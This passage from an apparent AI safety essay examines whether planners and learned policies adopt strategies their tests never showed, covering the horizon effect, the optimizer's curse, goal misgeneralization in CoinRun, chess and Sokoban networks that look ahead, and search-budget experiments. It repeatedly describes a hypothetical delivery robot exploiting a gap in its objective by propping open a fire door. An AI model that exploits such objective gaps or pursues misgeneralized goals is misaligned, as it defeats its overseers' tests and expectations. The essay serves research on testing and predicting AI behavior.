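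White has given up a pawn, and the bishop is still threatened. On the next move the program searches for another delaying move, and might give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one. The losses came from replanning with the same short horizon each time, and no single search had chosen the whole series.

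Berliner also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which the program pursues a gain that won't last. In one of his positions, White would like a knight on a central square, but a pawn can drive it away immediately. A program that searches five plies ahead finds a series of exchanges that puts the knight there at the fifth ply, just before the pawn can move. It makes these irreversible exchanges for an advantage that disappears on the next turn.

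Looking further ahead doesn't always fix this problem. Some chess programmers had their programs extend a promising line by two plies to check that the advantage was still there. Berliner replied that this catches threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take two. A longer horizon can even introduce the error. At Samiei and colleagues' fork, a planner that looks one step ahead goes left and gets 10. One that looks two steps ahead goes right for the 50, doesn't predict the loss of 50 on the third step, and ends up with nothing. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) describes a similar "end-of-horizon effect" in planning under uncertainty.

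### Plans that the world model overrates

Errors in the world model can also lead a planner to new strategies. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, and that prediction may be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. If the robot's model treats glass as open space, a route through a glass door looks like an excellent shortcut, and the planner will pick it.

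This tendency gets stronger as the search widens. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten predictions will be about 1.5 points too high. With 1,000 such plans, it will be about 3.2 points too high, even though the model is no less accurate, because the planner is selecting from more errors. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. When the plans aren't equally good, it can lead the planner to pass over a sound plan for a worse one that the model overrates.

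Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect in small, randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. They repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which a planner learned a model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behavior, then computed the best policy in that model using various discount factors. The researchers measured how well each policy did in the true problem, which had a discount factor of 0.99. Planning with intermediate values worked better than planning with 0.99, and the best value rose as the planner got more data. A higher discount factor makes the planner look further ahead, which led to worse decisions when the model was poor.

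Tests at short horizons may not show how a planner will behave at longer ones. They may show that the two predictions behind a two-step plan are good enough, but a twenty-step plan may depend on predictions about situations for which the model had little or no data.

### Limits on how new a strategy can be

The word "arbitrarily" in Millidge's claim is too strong for any particular planner. If the horizon stays at 7 and the search already covers every plan, a thousand times more computing power won't change which plan the planner chooses. He assumes that the planner uses the extra power to search to any depth, but searching deeper exhaustively takes much more computation. If propping the door open took 15 steps instead of 5, the plan would first win at a horizon of 23, and a full search with four actions per step would need about 94 trillion nodes.

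Pruning the search reduces the computation needed to look further ahead, though. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, followed only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average. At 1.5, a tree eight steps deep has about 75 nodes instead of 87,381. But a program that prunes can miss a plan whose first step looks unpromising, and the fire-door plan starts with five steps that earn nothing.

The objective also limits which strategies a planner adopts. If the robot's planner discounts later rewards by a factor below about 0.80 per step, the fire-door plan never beats the round, however far ahead the planner looks. With a factor of 0.9, the fire-door plan wins, but the planner needs a horizon of 10 instead of 8. More generally, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) reports an earlier result that, with discounting, a planner can come within any chosen margin of the best possible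 return by looking a finite distance ahead. Similarly, *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) reports that the profit from scheduling when a battery charges and discharges stops rising once the planning window reaches a certain length, even with perfect forecasts.

These results limit how much a planner can gain from a longer horizon, but not how differently it can behave. At a horizon of 8, the robot gains a single point by propping open a fire door.

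Arumugam and colleagues measured a limit on behavior more directly by counting how many different policies could be the best one in a small problem. They fixed the rewards and varied how actions led from state to state. A problem with ten states and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. With a discount factor of 0, only one could be best, because the planner takes the larger immediate reward and the world model doesn't matter. The number rose gradually with the discount factor, to about 20 at 0.99 according to the formula the researchers fitted. So a planner with a given objective may never adopt most of the possible policies, whatever the world is like. But these problems are far simpler than a building, and Jiang and colleagues' theoretical maximum is the full set of possible policies, so the result shows only that an objective *can* rule out most behavior.

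The model and the action set also limit which plans the planner can choose. It can't prop open a door if it has no arm, and it won't choose to if its model can't predict that a wedge holds a door open. An engineer who knows what the model leaves out can rule out whole families of plans, but the planner may also overrate plans whose results depend on what is left out.

### Learned policies jump too

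Another reply to Millidge is that a learned policy's behavior can also change suddenly. At the junction with the cleaning cart, the robot's network gave 0.61 to waiting and 0.31 to turning left, and a change in the lighting might reverse their order. A commenter on Conjecture's essay doubted its claim that the behavior of learned policies in unfamiliar situations can be characterized precisely in advance. The commenter wrote that larger networks with more data may make fewer mistakes there, but that it is hard to say how many fewer because nobody can measure performance on every kind of unfamiliar situation.

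This reply is right about the jumps, but the two kinds of system jump in different ways. When a planner changes its behavior, it moves to a plan that its search scored above the old one. The fire-door plan consists of several actions that are useless separately and must come in the right order. A planner can carry them out correctly the first time because it has already put them together in its world model. In an unfamiliar situation, a learned policy does whatever its network computes, which might be skillful, but no step in the computation checks that it serves the objective. If the objective has a gap, like the missing penalty for fire doors, a planner's search will tend to find it once the search is wide enough, while a policy would have to learn the trick in training or come upon it by accident.

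### Predicting results instead of moves

Because a planner's jumps serve its objective, their results are also easier to predict. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being unable to predict a capable system's actions but able to predict their results. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, but they knew it would steer toward winning positions.

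The entry then describes a hypothetical opponent called RandomBlue. An observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's predictions for any single move are the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An improbable move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means that the search found something the observer missed, as AlphaGo's search did with move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

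The delivery robot's engineers can reason in the same way. Before they raise the horizon to 8, they know that the ordinary round will still be available and will be worth 8 points. So even if they haven't thought of the fire door, they can know that the planner's chosen plan will have a predicted return of at least 8, provided that the search still examines the round.

But the prediction covers only what the objective measures, which doesn't include the state of the fire door. It also applies to the predicted return, which can be well above the real return because of the horizon effect or an error in the world model. Berliner's chess program, for example, wrongly predicted that it would keep its bishop. To be confident about results, we therefore need evidence that the model is accurate and the horizon is long enough, which a record of past moves doesn't provide by itself.

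Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. The robot's junction was one of these. It had three actions and 27 plans, so an engineer could work through the plans by hand and predict the robot's exact move.

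## Does a learned policy stay within the heuristics its tests showed?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ties an action to a feature of the situation, such as "wait when a cart blocks the way". One natural view is that a learned policy is a collection of such rules. If so, testers who have seen the rules in use can expect the policy to keep following them after testing, because it runs no search that could find new behavior.

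There is a good case that a learned policy stays within the heuristics its tests showed. The same observation always produces the same action scores, even on a faster processor. A typical network also does a fixed amount of computation for each decision, which limits how complicated a plan it could work out before acting.

But a fixed function has an output for every possible input, including those nobody tested. Training adjusts the weights using only the situations in the training data, and in other situations the output depends on how the network generalizes. Suppose all the carts in the training building were orange. A network that waits behind carts might have learned to wait for carts or to wait for orange things, and the two rules give the same results until there is an orange chair in the corridor. So even if a policy follows heuristics, the testers may have misidentified them.

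### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that a policy can remain skillful in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. They call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a capability failure, where the policy stops doing anything sensible.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The network had no memory of earlier frames and did no search, so it was strictly a learned policy. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The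 character still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but the coin's position was the same in all of them. In tests on more levels of the same kind, the policy would have reliably collected the coin. But its behavior also fitted at least two other descriptions, "go to the wall" and "go right". To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "go right" was the better description.

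The training method also produced a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates the return from each situation and guides the policy's learning. The critic had learned something different from the policy. Its estimates were highest when the character was against the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A hybrid system that used this critic to score positions in a search would probably have steered the character to the wall and kept it there.

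In another experiment, the researchers trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third experiment, the policy earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

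More varied training can help. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the policy was much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a policy trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the reward during training was always somewhere in an upper-right region, Langosco and colleagues' policy kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

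Testers can use the same method. If they move the coin in 10 of 500 trials, a policy that ignores coins will fail most of those 10. The test is easy to run, but someone has to think of moving the coin or use a program that varies the conditions automatically.

The original policy may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed fewer coins than a policy that couldn't see them would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that its own standard agent was 3.63% ahead of a baseline, and suggested that the whole difference might be due to skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

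Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell misdirected skill from incompetence using behavior alone. They compare two explanations of a path: an agent is pursuing a goal, or a "device" is reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, they count it as goal misgeneralization. On a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The researchers scripted these paths, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger problems. A high probability also doesn't mean that the system searches, because a network can follow a simple rule like "go right" without comparing plans.

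The CoinRun policy arguably did stay within a heuristic, since it went right in both training and the tests. If the testers had reported that it "collects coins", the mistake would have been theirs. With a runtime planner that has a hand-written objective, they could at least have checked whether the objective includes coins.

### Matching a planner's play

Learned policies can acquire more than crude rules like "go right," so testers may not be able to list everything a policy has learned. In chess, for example, a single pass through a network can contain much more than a rule of that sort.

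Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. For every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, they ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. It does not search through the opponent's possible replies, so any information the network contains about later moves comes from training.

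The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was correct. AlphaZero solved 95.6% when it searched with 400 simulations per move and 56.1% when it used its policy network alone. Memorization can't explain the result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. Against other programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 with the settings used to produce the training data. By the usual rating formula, that gap means Stockfish would take about 91% of the points against the network.

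Ruoss and colleagues suggested several explanations for the difference between the two ratings. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups of players also rarely meet, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a later paper on chess networks that play almost without search, uses the word "master" instead and says that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. The opponents are part of the test distribution, and changing them here moved the rating by almost 600 points.

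The network sometimes drew or even lost games it had been winning easily. It would start on one winning line and switch to another on the next move, because Stockfish's estimates give a forced checkmate in three moves and one in five the same 100% chance of winning. A test that judged each move separately would have passed every move up to the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by having Stockfish take over in such positions. The network's input also didn't include earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

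So the imitation was good but incomplete, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't know whether larger networks would close the gap. Later networks have come closer to the best human play. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from a Leela Chess Zero network trained to predict the share of visits that a tree search gave to each move. The paper argues that imitating a search is poorly suited to playing without one, and trains the network further to overcome that limit.

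### Inheriting a planner's unwanted plans

The chess results weaken Millidge's contrast between learned policies and systems that plan by runtime search. He argued that a policy's behavior mostly stays close to its training data. That is reassuring only if the data contain nothing unwanted, and the data may have come from a planner.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers find their planner too slow. They record a year of its behavior at a horizon of 8 and train a network to imitate it. The planner props open the fire door, so the network learns to do the same. Collecting more data makes this worse, because more of the planner's rare strategies get into the training set. To remove the bad examples, the designers would have to recognize them, and if they could describe every unwanted plan, they could also have stopped the planner from choosing it.

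This objection is right that the search behind an unwanted strategy can happen anywhere in the policy's history, not only when the policy acts. AlphaZero's policy network is a familiar example, since its training pushes it toward the results of search.

The two systems still differ in when the behavior arises. The network's habit of propping open the door exists before the tests begin, so a trial in the right part of the building can reveal it. The planner may start propping open the door a week after its last test, when someone raises the horizon from 7 to 8. An engineer can also search the recordings, which are finite, for anything the test oracle would reject.

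Ruoss and colleagues also note that a network like theirs, which learns from a strong engine's answers, is unlikely to do much better than the engine and is therefore unlikely to bring large, unknown new capabilities. AlphaZero's training isn't limited in this way, because each improvement in the network also improves the search that produces its next training examples.

A network that imitates a planner can also use the planner's strategy in the wrong place. The planner props open the fire door only when doing so earns more points. The network has learned the kinds of situations in which the planner tends to do this, so it may prop the door open in a corridor that looks similar but has no shortcut behind the door.

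### Looking ahead inside a network

Good play doesn't show how a network chooses its moves. The network might rely on a very large stock of patterns, or it might have learned to work out the consequences of future moves internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for the second possibility in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally uses the network to guide a tree search, but the researchers studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it computes about a particular square.

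The test used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because the chess network solved them and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes the knight, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight. If the network looks ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

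The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece. Then they copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the correct move's log odds fell. (The log odds of a move with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).) When they patched the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in the example, at layer 10, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. They also patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the immediate move and the one they had altered. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 37%.

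They also found one component that often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. It does so through a single number, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network. Setting that number to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the later move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random weights.

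These experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it when choosing the present one but, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that it compares several lines of play as a runtime planner does. The puzzles were also unusually hard, and the network had solved them all, so they provide little evidence of how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How the network looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

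But the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by the same selection rules. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead worked normally.

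The correct move in a forgotten puzzle was usually a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to counteract that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This partly supports the idea that policies follow heuristics, since a learned preference for safety overrode a calculation. But a tester who saw only the final moves would have concluded that the network couldn't solve these positions, when it had already computed much of the solution. Further training that weakened the preference for safety, or a different way of using the network, might bring out a skill that no test had shown. The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles its estimate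 was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Even a one-step search using these estimates would usually have ranked the correct move above the network's choice.

### A learned policy that plans

The best evidence that a learned policy can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so one wrong move can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, but it has a memory laid out like the 8 × 8 board and updates this memory three times before each move.

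The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict two things about each square from the agent's memory: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these predictions looked like a plan, with connected paths leading from boxes to targets. From one update to the next, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one.

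A plan that an observer can read might still have no effect on what the agent does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered its memory so that the plan used the long route, and counted how often the agent solved the level that way.

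| What the researchers redirected | Layer of the network | Success with the learned plan signals | Success with random signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random signals varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain in some rows. But the effect on box routes at layer 3 is clearly large. This agent therefore seems to count as a runtime planner, even though its network's weights are fixed after training.

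It even has something like a search budget. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, it got 15 extra updates of its memory. Its plans became more accurate, and it solved levels that it otherwise failed. Imagine a delivery robot with a network like this, stuck behind a cleaning cart. It could revise its plan while it waited, and after five seconds it might choose a route that it would never have chosen on arrival. Testers who always gave it a clear corridor wouldn't see this. (Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, also make use of extra computation.)

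The agent also formed plans in levels unlike its training levels, including ones with extra boxes and ones where walls appeared and disappeared. But Sokoban is a small world with simple rules, and the agent's grid-shaped memory suits it well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other type of network and one other game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

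### Can behavior reveal how a system chooses?

All of these researchers had to look inside the network. Animal psychologists faced the same question much earlier and designed an experiment that relies only on observing behavior.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and taught the rats to dislike one of the foods by following it with an injection that made them ill. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever food pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*.

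The design depends on withholding the food, because rats that still received it could have learned from the unpleasant results of pressing. To press less without that experience, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad. A habit formed by past rewards would have continued unchanged. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing almost as if the food were still good. The same animal can therefore pass the test early in training and fail it later.

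Devaluation tests separate actions that depend on the present value of their outcome from actions that depend only on past reward. They can't show when the animal or program linked the action to its outcome's current value. A program might use its world model to update its policy overnight, then pass the test the next day by running the learned policy without any search. A policy that takes the current value of each outcome as an input would also pass.

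Harm van Seijen and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning in 2020, in a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. For example, suppose the delivery robot can end its shift at either of two depots, one worth 4 points and the other 2. It learns to go to the first from anywhere in the building. The owners then cut the first depot's value to 1, and the robot experiences the change only on short trips that start near that depot. They then return the robot to the far end of the building, from which it has not travelled to the first depot since the change. A system that plans with an accurate model should go straight to the second depot. A system without a model should keep going to the first until it has made the long trip enough times to unlearn it. LoCA measures how much reward the system loses while it adapts.

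A quick change of route is evidence that the system can apply a local change to distant situations but, as with devaluation, not that it searches at the moment of action. A slow change doesn't rule out search either. MuZero, which plans with a learned world model, adapted poorly when van Seijen and colleagues tested it. A planner can fail because its model is slow to learn the new value, or because its search relies on outdated learned estimates.

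Both procedures also require a system that keeps learning between the two phases. Many deployed policies don't keep learning, so they would fail regardless of how they choose actions. A planner with a fixed, hand-written objective would also fail until someone edited the objective.

Another behavioral test is to give a system more time to compute, which can be done even with a frozen network. Researchers already knew that Sokoban agents of this type did better with extra time before Bush and colleagues examined one. But Bush and colleagues point out that a mechanism other than planning could have caused the improvement, and they needed experiments on the agent's memory to make the case for planning.

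### What broad competence implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes must stay constant. The agent receives a goal along with the situation. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

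Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the delivery robot pushes it. We give the robot the goal "either the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than 30 times", and its first action shows which option it has chosen. We then repeat the test with 31, 32 and so on. A competent robot chooses the likelier option each time, so the number at which it switches is close to the expected number of openings in 100 pushes. We can get this estimate without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

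For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the maximum error is about 0.07 when n is 101. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error rises to 0.1, so even an agent that often fails must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. For a rare event with P = 0.01 and the same n, the error can be 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so a robot could meet the standard without having learned that a door occasionally shatters.

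Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve every goal that concerns only the result of its next action while its policy reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. Tests that check one step at a time therefore can't establish that a policy contains a world model, however many it passes.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even when the agents broke the theorem's conditions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent did well on average. The theorem covers only fully observable environments, which excludes most robots. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partially observable environments.

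The result undermines the idea that a broadly capable policy could be only a set of shallow rules, because such a policy's behavior must contain detailed information about what leads to what. But the theorem's premise, competence across a family of long goals, is hard to establish by testing. The CoinRun policy had only ever had one goal, and passing a few tests is weak evidence of competence on the rest of the family.

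The theorem also does not separate learned policies from planners. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal in every situation would satisfy all the conditions. We could recover an accurate world model from the table by querying it about sticky doors, even though acting on it only requires looking up an entry.

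## What have experiments found when planners were tested under changed conditions?

A planner can adopt a strategy that never appeared in testing, but we can't infer from the mechanism how often this happens. Researchers have given trained planners larger search budgets, better world models, different search algorithms, new opponents and unfamiliar scenes. Some of these changes produced new behavior. Many made little difference to the results, and a few made the planner much worse.

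### A move that people rarely play

The best-known example of a new strategy from a planner is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, by first training a policy network to predict human experts' moves. It then improved a copy of that network through self-play, trained another network to predict the winner from a position, and combined the networks with tree search.

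In a statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind estimated from its own data that the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points are open. If nearly all of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a player who chose moves according to those probabilities would pick one of them about 3% of the time, usually a bad one. AlphaGo's move was different because the program rated it above the moves people prefer and went on to win the game.

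It is less clear how much search during the game contributed to move 37. Tests of the human-trained network alone would probably never have revealed the move. But AlphaGo had also learned from games against itself, which may have taught it to value positions like the one that followed. Separating the two influences would require rerunning AlphaGo from the same position with different amounts of search, including none. The published odds compare AlphaGo only with people. They are good evidence that a hybrid can depart from what one of its networks learned, but weaker evidence that search during the game produced the departure.

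### More search for a trained agent

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* tested the effect of search more systematically, by training MuZero agents on eight tasks and then changing how the agents searched. The tasks were Sokoban, Go on a small board, three Atari-style games and three simulated control problems.

The first experiment measured how much search contributes during training and during action, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training and acted without search had a median score of 46.7. Using full search in training raised the median to 90.3, even though the agents still acted without search. Adding search at test time contributed the last 9.7 points. In most tasks, then, training with search gave the agents much of the benefit of planning before they were tested.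 The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where search at test time helped substantially.

The researchers then increased the search budget on seven of the tasks, leaving out Go. These agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per decision. With 625 simulations, their median score was 4.7 points lower than with their original budgets, possibly because errors in the learned world model built up over longer predictions.

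Replacing the learned model with the environment's simulator removed those errors, but the agents still gained only about 2 points at the median. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, with a score that more than doubled with 625 simulations. However, the simulator contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Changing the search algorithm had a much larger effect. MuZero normally uses its policy network to concentrate the search on promising actions. Replacing this guided search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, sharply reduced performance, regardless of the amount of search. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try all five actions once. The planner then took the action with the highest estimated value and did substantially worse than the policy network alone.

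The collapse also happened with the perfect simulator, so the world model didn't cause it. The results suggested that the value estimates were unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. The normal search mostly avoids those actions, so tests with it would not have revealed the problem. A test report for a planner therefore needs to name the search algorithm as well as the horizon and budget.

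In the same study, the researchers also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them in new mazes. With the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, then reduced it sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance leveled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and it fell again at 3,125 simulations.

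These results are evidence against the idea that extra search reliably gives a trained agent new abilities. They are weaker evidence about whether it produces new strategies, because the researchers measured reward, and two quite different strategies can earn the same reward.

### Different actions with the same success rate

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that control simulated robots using learned visual world models. In one task, Push-T, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, predicts their results, and uses the best ones to guide the next round. After 30 rounds, it has scored 9,000 sequences.

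With a budget of 8 rounds and 2,400 sequences, one of these planners took different actions and followed a different path to the goal than it did with the other budget, but it succeeded in 96% of episodes with both. A test oracle that checks only the block's final position can't detect this change, which would have mattered if an object that could be knocked over had been on one of the paths.

Li and colleagues looked for the smallest budget that was good enough for each task. Their method runs the planner with a small budget and with the full budget from the same starting positions, then counts the episodes in which only one of the two succeeds. It accepts the smaller budget if their statistical model gives at least a 95% probability that the success rate falls by no more than 2 percentage points.

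They applied this to 16 combinations of world model and task. The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full budget but ranged from 3.3% to 80%, so a budget sufficient for one task could be far too small for another. On new episodes, success was at most 2 points below the full-budget rate in 14 of the 16 combinations, and the largest drop was 6 points. With only 100 episodes per evaluation, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

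More search sometimes made performance worse. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, one planner succeeded in all of its episodes with 300 sequences and in 85% with 9,000. A tester who assumed that extra search does no harm would have approved the larger budget after testing only the smaller one.

### When better plans exist but the planner misses them

Search can change the outcome only if at least one candidate plan is better than the usual choice and the planner can recognize it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured these two requirements separately in *Beyond Visual Quality*. They used a *world action model*, a network that produces a sequence of actions and a picture of the expected result. A controller can turn such a network into a planner by sampling several of these pairs, scoring the pictures and carrying out the actions paired with the best-scoring picture.

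In a simulated kitchen, researchers recorded 48 decision points, sampled 16 possible action sequences at each one, and tried all 16 from the same state. After each sequence, the same learned policy tried to finish the task. Picking sequences at random would have led to success 68.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a controller that knew the outcomes in advance and picked a successful sequence whenever there was one.

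All of this possible improvement came from six of the 48 decisions. At the other 42, the 16 sequences either all led to success or all led to failure, so the choice between them made no difference. At the six, an average of 17.7% of the sequences succeeded. Always choosing a successful sequence would therefore add 82.3 percentage points at those six decisions, or about 10.3 points overall.

None of the three scoring methods that Yuan and colleagues tested on these decisions achieved this improvement. The network's own value estimate picked a failing sequence at all six, and so did a vision-language model that judged progress from the pictures. A measure of image similarity picked one successful sequence, about as many as expected from random choice. Six decisions are too few to rank the methods, but a second experiment, with 64 decision points from different stages of the tasks, also found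 a gap between the value estimate and perfect choice. Random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, the value estimate 51.6%, and perfect choice 59.4%.

More varied candidates didn't help either. When the researchers selected sequences whose actions differed more from one another, the success rate with the best candidate always chosen stayed the same. Unfamiliar movements often led to the same outcome as familiar ones.

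### When to trust a plan from a learned model

A planner that overrates a bad plan can do worse than a system that ignores its world model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, studied when a system should abandon its default action for one that a learned model predicts will be better. They accept the change only if

predicted advantage > limit on the model's error + limit on the estimation error

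In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule reduced harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 proposed decisions. It needs a lot of evidence when the advantage is small, because confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as much evidence.

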